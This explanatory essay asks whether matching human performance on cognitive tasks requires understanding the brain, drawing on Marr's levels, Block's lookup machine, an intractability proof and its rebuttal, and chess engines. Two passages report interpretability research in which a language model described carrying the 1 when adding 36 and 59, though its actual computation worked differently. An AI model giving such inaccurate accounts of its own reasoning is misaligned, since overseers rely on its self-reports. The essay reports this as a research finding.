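# Is understanding the brain necessary for matching human performance on cognitive tasks?

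## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Neuroscience is the study of brains and nervous systems. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do what people do by thinking. The two fields have been linked since 1943. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts how Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts that year described the brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that networks of such devices could do simple calculations. Researchers still disagree about how far AI depends on neuroscience.

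The question is whether anyone needs to understand the brain to build a machine that thinks through a task as well as people do. Computers already play chess better than any person. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report by neuroscientists and engineers, observes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have matched or exceeded human performance on a range of language tasks, though they work significantly differently from brains. Engineers built these systems even though nobody can yet fully explain how a brain chooses a chess move or composes a sentence. Often they cannot explain how their own machines work either. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's researchers admit that they do not understand most of what their models do.

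### Necessary, helpful or a distraction

People who argue about this question often treat three different claims as one. The first is that understanding the brain is necessary, meaning that nobody can build a machine that matches people at a task without first learning how brains do it. The second, weaker claim is that this understanding is helpful because it makes success faster, cheaper or more likely. The third is that it is a distraction, because the same effort put into something else would improve the machine more.

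One machine that matches human performance on a task is enough to show that understanding the brain is not necessary for that task, provided its builders did not know how the brain does it. It does not show whether that knowledge would have let them build the machine ten years sooner. Anyone who argues that studying the brain is a distraction because it is unnecessary must therefore also show that it takes more effort than it saves. That might be true for chess but not for robotics, or true of the brain's wiring diagrams but not of its learning rules.

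Hassabis et al. (2017) argue in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that neuroscience is helpful to AI. They call it a rich source of inspiration for new algorithms, complementary to the mathematical and logic-based methods that have dominated the field, but this does not imply that it is necessary. The computer scientist Rich Sutton comes closer to claiming that brain research is a distraction. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which exploit computation have proved the most effective over 70 years of AI research, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In a passage reproduced in *The bitter lesson of AI research*, he advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds, and to build in only methods that can discover such contents. He is objecting to hand-built knowledge, and a learning rule found in animals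 could well be one of the general methods he favours, so his advice does not imply that all brain research is a distraction.

### What counts as matching people

A cognitive task is one that a person does by thinking rather than by physical skill, with a stated way of telling success from failure. Adding up a bill is a cognitive task, and so is translating a letter once someone has decided how to grade the translation, but juggling is not. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) draws a similar line for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. It leaves out motor skills and touch to measure the mind rather than its "actuators or sensors".

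A machine matches human performance on a task when it scores as well as people do, however it works inside. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a way to test this. Testers would give the machine many tasks it has not met before, give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, and calculate the share of people the machine outscores. The machine would gain no marks for resembling a brain. Brain research does help determine what to test, since the ten abilities on the list, including memory, attention and reasoning, come from psychology and neuroscience, but this is different from helping to build a machine that does well on the tests.

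"As well as people" also needs a reference group, because a chess program could beat most adults and still lose to most club players. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An earlier scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises, compares machines with skilled adults. On that scale, a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th.

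The answer also depends on the range of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) discusses tests that require parity with a well-educated adult across a whole profile of abilities. The systems researchers tested in 2025 did very well on knowledge but badly at storing long-term memories, so they failed overall. Two people can agree on every score and still disagree about whether machines "match humans" if one means on a single task and the other means on all of them.

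### The score, the learning and the process

Even on a single task, a machine might match a person in its score, in what it took to learn the task, or in how it gets its answers.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued for distinguishing a system's score on a task from its ability to learn (Chollet, 2019). Experimenters can give a system almost any level of skill by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. The same skill is not good evidence of that ability in a program whose makers put it there by other means. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A related measure is sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience a system needs to reach a given level of performance.

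People still look strong on this measure. A position paper from the same workshop, also called *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), contrasts a child who learns to recognise dogs from a handful of examples with language models that need effectively the entire internet. It puts the electricity for training a leading model at about 50 gigawatt-hours and the power of a brain at roughly 20 watts. At that rate a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years, or one part in 14,000 of the model's total. These comparisons somewhat favour the brain, because the child has learned one category while the model has learned thousands of subjects, one training run serves many users, and evolution had shaped the brain long before the child saw a dog. The gap is still large, and a high score does not reduce it. How fast a trained system responds is a separate matter, which Burnell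 and colleagues would measure alongside their ten abilities.

Two pupils can get the same score through different inner processes. When a teacher asks for 36 plus 59, both answer 95, but one adds the columns and carries, while the other remembers the answer.

Whether a builder must understand the brain depends on whether the aim is to match the brain's process, people's scores, or how efficiently people learn. For the brain's process, the answer is close to yes by definition, because a builder who hit on that process by luck could not know it without knowing what the brain does. Matching people's scores is defined without reference to the brain, so only evidence about tasks and machines can settle whether it requires understanding the brain in practice. A tester can also measure learning efficiency from outside, but the evidence on it is different because a machine can equal people's scores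 after training on far more data than any person meets in a lifetime.

### Marr's three levels

"Understanding the brain" is ambiguous too. Burnell and colleagues rely on a distinction between levels of description that comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr's *Vision* (1982) compares a mathematical formula for filtering an image, a piece of retina that he believed does roughly that filtering, and a silicon chip that engineers had built to do it. He argues that the three are alike at the most general level of description, but they differ at every level below it.

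Marr explains the levels with a supermarket cash register. The top level, which he calls the computational theory, is what the machine does and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not change the total, and neither should paying for them in two separate piles. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition, and they hold in any notation for numbers.

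The middle level covers the representation (the form in which the machine holds the numbers) and the algorithm (the steps it takes). With Arabic numerals, a register can add from the right and carry. For 36 and 59, 6 plus 9 makes 15, so it writes 5 and carries 1; then 3, 5 and 1 make 9, and the total is 95. Roman numerals would need different steps. The bottom level is the hardware, which in a modern register is wires and transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm on different hardware. Marr also gives the example of a computer that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, and that never loses at noughts and crosses.

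The same three questions apply to the brain, and different kinds of research bear on each. For vision they come out roughly as follows.

| Level | Question about vision | Research that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Computational theory | What must vision work out from an image, and why? | Analysis of the task, such as how light and surfaces produce an image |
| Representation and algorithm | In what form does the brain hold the information, and what steps does it take? | Psychophysics, the study of what people perceive and where they go wrong, with some help from recordings of neurons |
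| Hardware | Which cells and connections carry out the steps? | Anatomy and most of physiology |

A correct account at one level does not guarantee a correct account at the next. In 1976, Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio devised an algorithm for stereo vision, which recovers depth by matching points in the two eyes' images. Experiments on human perception then persuaded them that the brain does not use this algorithm, and in 1979 they proposed a second one that fitted human perception better. Their account of the problem did not change. Knowing the hardware can also leave the other levels unexplained. Zador and colleagues, who want AI to learn more from brains, note that scientists have mapped the roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections in the fruit fly's brain, but that such a map does not by itself explain behaviour. It becomes informative when combined with physiology and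 modelling.

The levels are not fully independent. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) held that the problem determines the computation, the available hardware determines the mechanisms, and the algorithm depends on both. Brains can easily grow connections in three dimensions, which favours doing many operations at once. The conventional computers of Marr's day had far fewer connections and often did better one step at a time. Part of what a brain does may therefore reflect what it is made of rather than what the task requires.

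So the claim that builders must understand the brain means something different at each level. At the top level it is nearly trivial, since every builder needs some statement of the task, or at least a way to mark the answers, and the brain is only one possible source. Marr thought this level mattered most, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. At the middle level the claim is substantive, because builders would have to learn the brain's own procedure. At the bottom level it is stronger still, because they would also have to know the brain's cells and wiring.

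### How a machine learns a procedure that nobody wrote

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies its inputs x by adjustable numbers called weights, w, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function f, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). These networks resemble the brain only loosely. Ullman, in *Science*, calls the deep network, the form now in common use, a highly reductionist approach to modelling the circuits of the cortex.

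Training sets the weights by small corrections. For example, suppose a unit with one input and no function f has a weight of 0.5. If the input is 2, the output is 1.0, and if the right answer is 1.4, the squared error is 0.16. Calculus gives the direction to change the weight to reduce that error. Here, raising the weight slightly to 0.58 brings the output to 1.16. A computer repeats this for every weight in the network over a vast number of examples. The builders choose the network's layout, the examples and the measure of error, but they do not write the procedure that the finished network follows.

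A language model is a neural network that learns in this way to predict the next word, or a missing one, in a very large body of text. Developers usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. Its weights stay fixed once it is in use. Fellous and colleagues contrast this with learning in animals, which involves changes over timescales from seconds to a lifetime.

Anthropic's researchers looked inside one such model while it added 36 and 59. One path through the network computed a rough size for the answer, another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. The researchers found neither the method taught in school nor a memorised table. When they asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described carrying the 1, probably because it had learned to explain sums from text that people wrote. The model and the cash register do the same thing at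 Marr's top level but use different procedures at the middle level. The researchers warn that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artefacts, so even for a two-digit sum the account is partial. It does show that builders can produce a working procedure without knowing what it is.

No system learns from data alone, because the same data always fit many rules. For example, infinitely many curves pass through three points on a graph. A program that can draw only straight lines needs very little data to settle on an answer, but it will do well only if the true relationship is a straight line. A learning system's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that make it prefer some solutions before it sees any data. Zador and colleagues find such a bias in the brain, where development produces cells that detect edges before any learning of a particular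 task begins. A system with a good bias needs fewer examples, though one with a weak bias may reach the same score if it is given more.

### The main camps

The NeuroAI camp, which includes Zador and colleagues, traces AI's major leaps to neuroscience. It doubts that scaling alone, meaning more computation, data and size without new design ideas, will give machines an animal's physical skill, adaptability and efficiency. The scaling camp, represented by Sutton, expects general methods and cheaper computation to win in the end. *Building Machines that Learn and Think Like People* presents the case of a group of cognitive scientists who want machines with human abilities such as causal reasoning and learning how to learn. *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* presents the view of sceptics who question the NeuroAI camp's account of history. They accept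 that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers but hold that most of the ideas travelled from AI to neuroscience.

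## The argument that any method will do

People who deny that builders need to understand the brain usually rely on a version of the argument below, which concerns one task at a time, such as translating a letter or choosing a chess move.

1. What counts as success fixes what the task is.
2. A system's score depends only on how often it succeeds, whatever method it uses.
3. Many different mechanisms can produce the same successes.
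4. People who do not know how the brain performs the task can find at least one such mechanism, unlike the brain's, with the time, money, data and computers they have. (This is the empirical premise.)
5. So understanding the brain is not necessary for matching human performance on the task.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. The premises about success and scores follow almost directly from the definition of a cognitive task. The premise that many mechanisms would do is only about what could exist. Only the empirical premise implies that someone has a working machine, and its truth depends on the task and the date. For chess, it was false in 1950, when no program could beat a strong player, but it is true now.

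The argument also requires slightly more than its conclusion needs, because the mechanism doesn't have to differ from the brain's. If builders trained a network that happened to use the brain's own mechanism, and they didn't recognise it, they would still have matched human performance without understanding the brain. A mechanism unlike the brain's is just the clearest case, because nobody can suspect the builders of having copied the brain.

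### What a score leaves out

The best-known example of this way of thinking is the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaces the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. The messages are typed so that voices and faces don't affect the result. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

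He also raised the objection that a machine might lose his game because its thinking was very different from a person's. Turing called this a very strong objection, but thought that nobody need worry about it if a machine did manage to play the game well, which he treated as good evidence of thought.

The game rewards resemblance to a person, whereas the argument above is about scoring as well as a person. Turing pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Similarly, a machine that multiplied ten-digit numbers instantly would give itself away in the game, although it would outscore everybody on a multiplication test.

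The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had less patience with Turing's starting question, whether machines can think. In a 1984 lecture he remarked that it is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. A submarine crosses the sea in the same time whether or not we call that swimming. The comparison is fair as far as performance goes, but it assumes that machines can match human performance. Dijkstra could take a submarine's abilities for granted because submarines already existed.

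For a few tasks, the method affects the score. An examiner may give marks for the working as well as the answer, or a question may be about the method itself, such as "How did you get that?" When Anthropic's researchers asked this of the model that had added 36 and 59, its total was right but its explanation that it had carried the 1 was wrong. A machine could match people at addition by any method, but to match them at reporting its own steps, its reports must fit the steps it takes.

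A short test can also give a method more credit than it deserves. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a program of about two hundred lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist. It looked for key words in what the user typed and responded to the one it ranked highest. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, "father" outranked "everybody" and the program asked what else came to mind about the father. If it found no key word, it might bring up an earlier remark that contained "my". People liked it, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately, but it rarely fooled people for long if they set out to probe it. "The same successes" must therefore mean the same successes on any question the tester might have asked, whether or not it came up, which makes the empirical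 premise harder to satisfy.

### One function, many mechanisms

Multiple realizability is the claim that physically different systems can carry out the same function. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with sorting. One algorithm, bubble sort, compares neighbouring numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, turning 3, 1, 2 into 1, 3, 2 and then into 1, 2, 3. Another, insertion sort, takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already taken, as a card player arranges a hand. Brains, computers, water pipes or a crowd of people can carry out either algorithm.

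The argument requires that different algorithms, in Marr's sense, can do the same task. If builders only moved the brain's own algorithm to new hardware, they might still have had to learn it from the brain. Algorithms with identical results can differ enormously in how much computation they need. To sort a million items in random order, bubble sort needs roughly 500 billion comparisons, while merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, needs about 20 million. The sorted lists alone would not show this 25,000-fold difference, which could determine whether the machine was worth building.

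The idea comes from the philosophy of mind. In the 1950s and 1960s, some philosophers held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, so that pain, for example, is a certain pattern of activity in nerve cells. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that an octopus and a mammal can both be hungry although their nervous systems are very different. If even one mental state has a different physical basis in two species, the theory is false. Putnam proposed instead that a state counts as hunger or pain because of what causes it, what behaviour it leads to and how it interacts with other states, a view called functionalism. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* cites Putnam for the simplest version, which identifies mental states with the states of a Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer.

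Block and Fodor separate the claim that pain in general is one kind of physical state from the weaker claim that each particular pain is some physical state or other. Putnam's octopus threatens the first claim but not the second. Jerry Fodor extended the objection to other sciences in 1974, using money as an example. People pay with strings of shells, banknotes and signed cheques, and an economic law may cover all of these payments even though they have nothing interesting in common physically.

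Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro think philosophers accepted all this too quickly. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), they argue that two things realise a function in different ways only if they differ in a way that affects how they perform it. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour do not qualify. They think many of the standard examples fail this test, and that good evidence that mental states have several physical realisations is rarer than most philosophers assume.

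Even if their criticism is entirely right, it doesn't weaken the argument about machines. That argument requires that there be different ways to sort, translate or play chess, and it doesn't depend on whether an octopus's hunger is the same state as a person's. Their test is still useful here because it excludes cases that don't count as different methods, such as the same network moved to faster chips.

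One can accept that many mechanisms would work and still doubt that anyone will find one without studying the brain. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, an article from the American software research company Galois, takes both positions. It points out that the first car makers probably did not study horse physiology closely, and allows that general machine intelligence might come from networks that look little like a brain. It nevertheless concludes that such intelligence depends on better theories of how circuits of neurons, at a scale between the single cell and the whole brain, support thinking. As support, it lists features that artificial networks leave out, including the many types of neuron and the growth of new connections. These omissions do not show that the features are necessary, as the article's own car example illustrates. The doubt is legitimate, however,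 because multiple realizability does not establish how hard the other mechanisms are to find.

### The machine that looks up every reply

A machine that Block imagined for another purpose shows how much harder it can be to find a method than to show that one exists. Programmers first list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's remarks all make sense. They might make that party's replies convincing by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine picks at random one of the listed conversations that begin with it and types out the second sentence. After the interrogator answers, the machine picks again from the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types out the fourth.

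If the programmers have done their job, the machine replies sensibly to anything. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers. The machine satisfies every premise of the argument except the empirical one, and simple arithmetic shows why.

Suppose that people choose from 50,000 words and that the conversation is 100 words long, which is less than a minute of speech. There are 50,000 possible first words, 50,000 × 50,000 possible pairs, and 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible sequences of 100. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store one entry, the table would need about 10³⁹⁰ universes.

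Most of these sequences are gibberish, so a fairer count is lower. Block mentions Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words. He also describes a tree-like version of the machine, in which the programmers write only one reply to each remark, so only the interrogator's choices multiply. The totals for 100 words depend on the assumptions as follows.

| Assumption | Entries |
|---|---|
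| Any of 50,000 words at each point | about 10⁴⁷⁰ |
| Any of the 850 words of Basic English at each point | about 10²⁹³ |
| Only ten sensible words at each point | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| Ten sensible words at each point, one stored reply to each remark, and half of the words are the interrogator's | 10⁵⁰ |

Even the smallest of these tables has about as many entries as the Earth has atoms, and a 200-word conversation would raise the number back to 10¹⁰⁰. Block's own estimate for an hour-long conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He starts from George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, guesses that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences per hour.

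Block accepts that this is more than the number of particles in the universe. But he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He adds that the machine might be physically possible if matter were infinitely divisible, and that a small set of stored conversations combined with tricks like Weizenbaum's might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. But he concedes that such tricks only postpone the explosion in the number of stored conversations, because the machine is designed to use memory in place of intelligence.

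Block's table is logically possible, but nobody could build it, because each extra word multiplies its size. A procedure that works out its answers can stay the same size as the questions get longer. For example, a table of sums for every pair of ten-digit numbers needs about 10²⁰ entries, while the rule for adding columns and carrying fits on a page and covers numbers of any length. A language model with a trillion weights is far too small to hold Block's table, so most of its replies must come from procedures that each handle a great many conversations.

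We can therefore infer something about a machine's method from its score plus a limit on its size, though not from the score alone. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, included this kind of limit in their account of intelligence, whose task they took to be averting an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that anyone who adds such a condition to the definition of intelligence has conceded his point, because the definition now refers to what happens inside the machine. He may be right about the word "intelligence", but builders face the limit however the word is defined. Whether the limit pushes machines towards brain-like methods is a separate question.

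### Understanding the words and getting them right

Block concludes that behaviour alone does not make a system intelligent, because it also matters how the system produces that behaviour. But he does not require machines to work as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, and whose minds turn out to work on quite different principles. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they were intelligent. His conclusion rules out certain ways of producing replies, such as looking them all up, but allows many others, including mechanisms very different from our own.

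John Searle's Chinese room, from his 1980 article *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, has a similar structure. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with an English rulebook for choosing which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those that come in. By following the rules, he gives answers that people outside cannot tell from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

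Searle and Block both assume that the performance is flawless. If the room gave poor answers, it would show nothing about whether good answers require understanding. A reader can therefore accept everything they say about minds and still expect a machine to match people in a Chinese examination. Disputes about what exactly the lookup machine lacks do not affect its score either. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, finds the evidence that the machine is unintelligent in its use of language rather than in its inner process.

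The objections would bear on performance if a lack of understanding made a machine fail. One could reasonably predict that a system without understanding will eventually meet a question its rules do not cover, and testers can check this by asking such questions. But that prediction is about whether a good enough method can be found, and Searle's room is no evidence for it because the room never fails.

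Another of Block's examples is a method that people could actually use. Jones, who may know little more about chess than how the pieces move, plays two grandmasters at once, with black on one board and white on the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, copies the second grandmaster's reply on the first, and so on. He is certain to score one point out of two, because he either draws both games or wins one and loses the other. For Block, this shows that a performance can be misleading when it echoes someone else's intelligence. It also shows that a person can match a skill by copying those who have it, without understanding their brains. But the method needs a grandmaster at the other board every time, so it could never produce a strong player where there was none.

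### Has anyone proved that learning cannot work?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive and computer scientists, claim to have proved that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. If correct, their theorem would undercut the empirical premise for the machines now in use.

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, n. If the time grows as n², for example, doubling the input quadruples the time. If it grows as 2ⁿ, an input of size 10 takes about a thousand steps and one of size 100 takes about 10³⁰. By the theorem, learning is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class that includes many famous scheduling and logic puzzles. The rest of the argument assumes that no fast algorithm exists for NP-hard problems, even one that uses random choices. Nearly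 all computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it, b. For every situation there is a set Bₛ of behaviours that people might display, out of a larger set B of all possible behaviours. Dr Ingenia must find a program, no longer than some limit K, whose behaviour A(s) satisfies

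Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the chance that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the chance of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a small margin. This margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, 10 of them human, and n is 100. A random choice succeeds 1% of the time, so with a margin of 1/n² the program has to succeed only 1.01% of the time.

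The other assumptions also make Dr Ingenia's task easier. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a suitable program certainly exists. She only needs a non-negligible chance of finding it. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the task is intractable under these assumptions, it must be at least as hard in real life.

The proof works by contradiction and uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each example pairs a string of n binary digits with a single digit, 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts the single digit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which is true, and Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the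 strings as situations and the single digits as human behaviour. She could run the method many times, test each resulting program on new examples and keep the best one. If that program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, and if it did not, there is almost certainly none. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's proof, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

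Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks, and that rigorous tests will keep exposing its difference from human cognition. They apply the theorem to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception as well as to the whole mind, because each capacity deals with an unlimited range of situations.

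Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap at the point where the learning method receives the new examples. The informal argument is about a method that learns from human behaviour, but the proof requires one that learns from any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method might do very well on human behaviour and fail completely on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction.

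He supports this by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct label for a photograph in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled pictures. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the photographs have a limited size, while intractability concerns what happens as inputs grow. But Guerzhoy also gives the example of telling dark pictures from bright ones by their average brightness. That is easy to learn at any size, and the same substitution would "prove" it intractable.

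He thinks the mistake is to draw conclusions about a particular case from the worst case. Some distributions are impossible to learn, such as one in which a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure designed to be irreversible, produces the behaviour. But nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that. It has a great deal of structure, and people's chess moves, for example, at least obey the rules. Structure can make a hard problem easy. For example, satisfying a set of logical conditions is NP-hard in general, but it becomes tractable when each condition involves only two terms.

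Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by arguing that some human behaviour might be unlearnable because people can carry out any algorithm they like. People have little working memory and would need pen and paper for a complicated procedure. Learning might become easy if the data included their written steps, and the problem would be artificial if the steps were left out. A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, because a learner with the right bias might succeed where a blind search would fail. Brain research is one possible source of such a bias, but the theorem does not imply that it is the only one.

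Guerzhoy argues that nobody has shown human behaviour to be intractable to learn, but he does not claim to have proved the opposite. In its Dutch report of a talk by van Rooij, the online language and literature journal Neerlandistiek (2024) also includes the qualification he insists on, that the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have answered Guerzhoy in print. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they invoke, also treats the proof as flawed and cites Guerzhoy. His own department at the University of Toronto hosts the paper, so its verdict may not be independent.

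Guerzhoy's criticism looks correct, and even a repaired theorem would not directly apply to task scores. Dr Ingenia succeeds when her program does what a person might do, including making mistakes. A chess program that won with moves no person would consider would fail her test. One could change the test so that Bₛ contained the correct answers instead of the human ones. The theorem would then be that no fast learner can master every task that some short program can perform. As Guerzhoy notes, computer scientists have known this since the 1980s, and it is compatible with fast learning on any particular task that people care about.

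There is also evidence that human behaviour is not among the worst cases, at least when it takes the form of text. A language model that picked the next word at random from 50,000 would be right about once in 50,000 tries, and real models are right far more often. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that no finite set of tests can refute a claim about unlimited growth. That is true, but for the same reason the claim implies little about any examination with questions of ordinary length.

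Even if the theorem did hold for human behaviour, it would not mean that builders had to study the brain. *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025), an essay on a philosophy blog, describes an earlier result by Patricia Rich, van Rooij and two colleagues. They showed that working out which mental processes produced a person's behaviour is intractable, and in some cases impossible for any algorithm, even with complete and error-free observations. If such worst-case results ruled out building a mind by learning from behaviour, they would also rule out explaining one by inference from behaviour. Cognitive scientists still try to explain minds this way, presumably because they expect real minds to have more structure than the worst case, and builders can reasonably hope for the same.

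## Chess, Go and language models built without a theory of the brain

The empirical premise is true of a task if somebody has built a machine that matches people at it without knowing how the brain performs the task. Chess is a good place to start because psychologists have studied chess players since the 1940s, so we can compare their findings with what engineers built.

### How a master finds a move

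The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Chase and Simon report in *Perception in Chess* (1973) that he found no large difference between masters and weaker players in how many possibilities they examined or how far ahead they looked. The masters were better because they thought of good moves early, while weaker players spent their time working out the consequences of bad ones.

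De Groot also found that masters could look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly. The psychologist William Chase and the AI pioneer Herbert Simon repeated this test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. In middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the same pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Three players is a very small sample, but the result agrees with de Groot's.

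Chase and Simon proposed that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, rather than simply having better memories. If people can hold about five items in mind, and a master recalls 20 pieces or more, each item must be a group of four or five pieces. They thought that recognising these groups also brings good moves to mind. Later estimates put the number of chunks a master knows at about 50,000.

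Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, repeated de Groot's thinking-aloud experiment with 48 Swiss players. The masters mentioned an average of 58 positions, at a rate of 4.8 per minute. The weakest group mentioned 34, a difference that could be due to chance. But the masters looked further ahead, at an average of 5.0 half-moves (moves by one side) against 2.9 for the weakest group. Skill therefore seems to involve some extra search as well as recognition. Other researchers have found that in very complicated positions, strong players search considerably more than weak ones, with counts sometimes ten times higher than in the older experiments.

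None of this research is detailed enough to build a chess program from, because it does not specify the 50,000 patterns or explain how recognising one leads to a move. Van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) note that psychologists have struggled even to build models that accurately predict an individual player's moves.

### Deep Blue's search

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It used 480 special-purpose chess chips to examine about 200 million positions per second, which no person could do.

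A program of this kind examines its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. It calculates a score for the position at the end of each line, then works backwards, assuming that each side will pick its best move. Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this computation without changing the result. Suppose the program has found that move A guarantees a score of at least +1. If it then finds one reply to move B that leaves it with −3, it can ignore every other reply to B, because B is already worse than A.

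The score comes from a formula. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the formula in Stockfish, a later program with a similar design. It multiplies each feature of the position, such as the pieces left or the safety of the king, by a weight and adds the results. A program that is a knight ahead (+3) and two pawns behind (−2), with an exposed king (−0.5), would score the position at +0.5.

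Deep Blue's engineers took the terms of their formula from chess books and added others to compensate for known weaknesses of computers. The machine contained a lot of human knowledge about chess but did not depend on any theory of how a master's brain recognises a good move.

### AlphaZero's learned judgement

Twenty years later, the AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero, a program that needed no chess books. The company gave it the rules and had it play against itself.

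AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and produces two things: a probability for each legal move, **p**, and a forecast of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. A search then plays out many continuations, concentrating on moves to which the network gives a high probability or a good forecast. This usually produces better move choices than the network's first guess. After each game, training adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce

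l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the actual result, so if the network forecast 0.2 and then won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term is smaller when the network's probabilities are closer to **π**, the share of the search that went to each move. The third discourages very large weights. The network learns to approximate the search's result without searching, which improves the next search.

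AlphaZero began with random weights and overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games it learned from. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72. Critics objected that the fixed minute per move and small memory allowance had handicapped Stockfish. Their objection casts doubt on which program was better, but Stockfish was already far stronger than any person.

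| Player | Positions per second | How the player judges a position |
|---|---|---|
| Human master | about 0.08 | Familiar patterns and some looking ahead |
| Deep Blue (1997) | 200 million | Formula based on chess books |
| Stockfish (2016) | 70 million | Hand-designed formula, partly tuned by computer |
| AlphaZero (2017) | 80,000 | Network trained on its own games |

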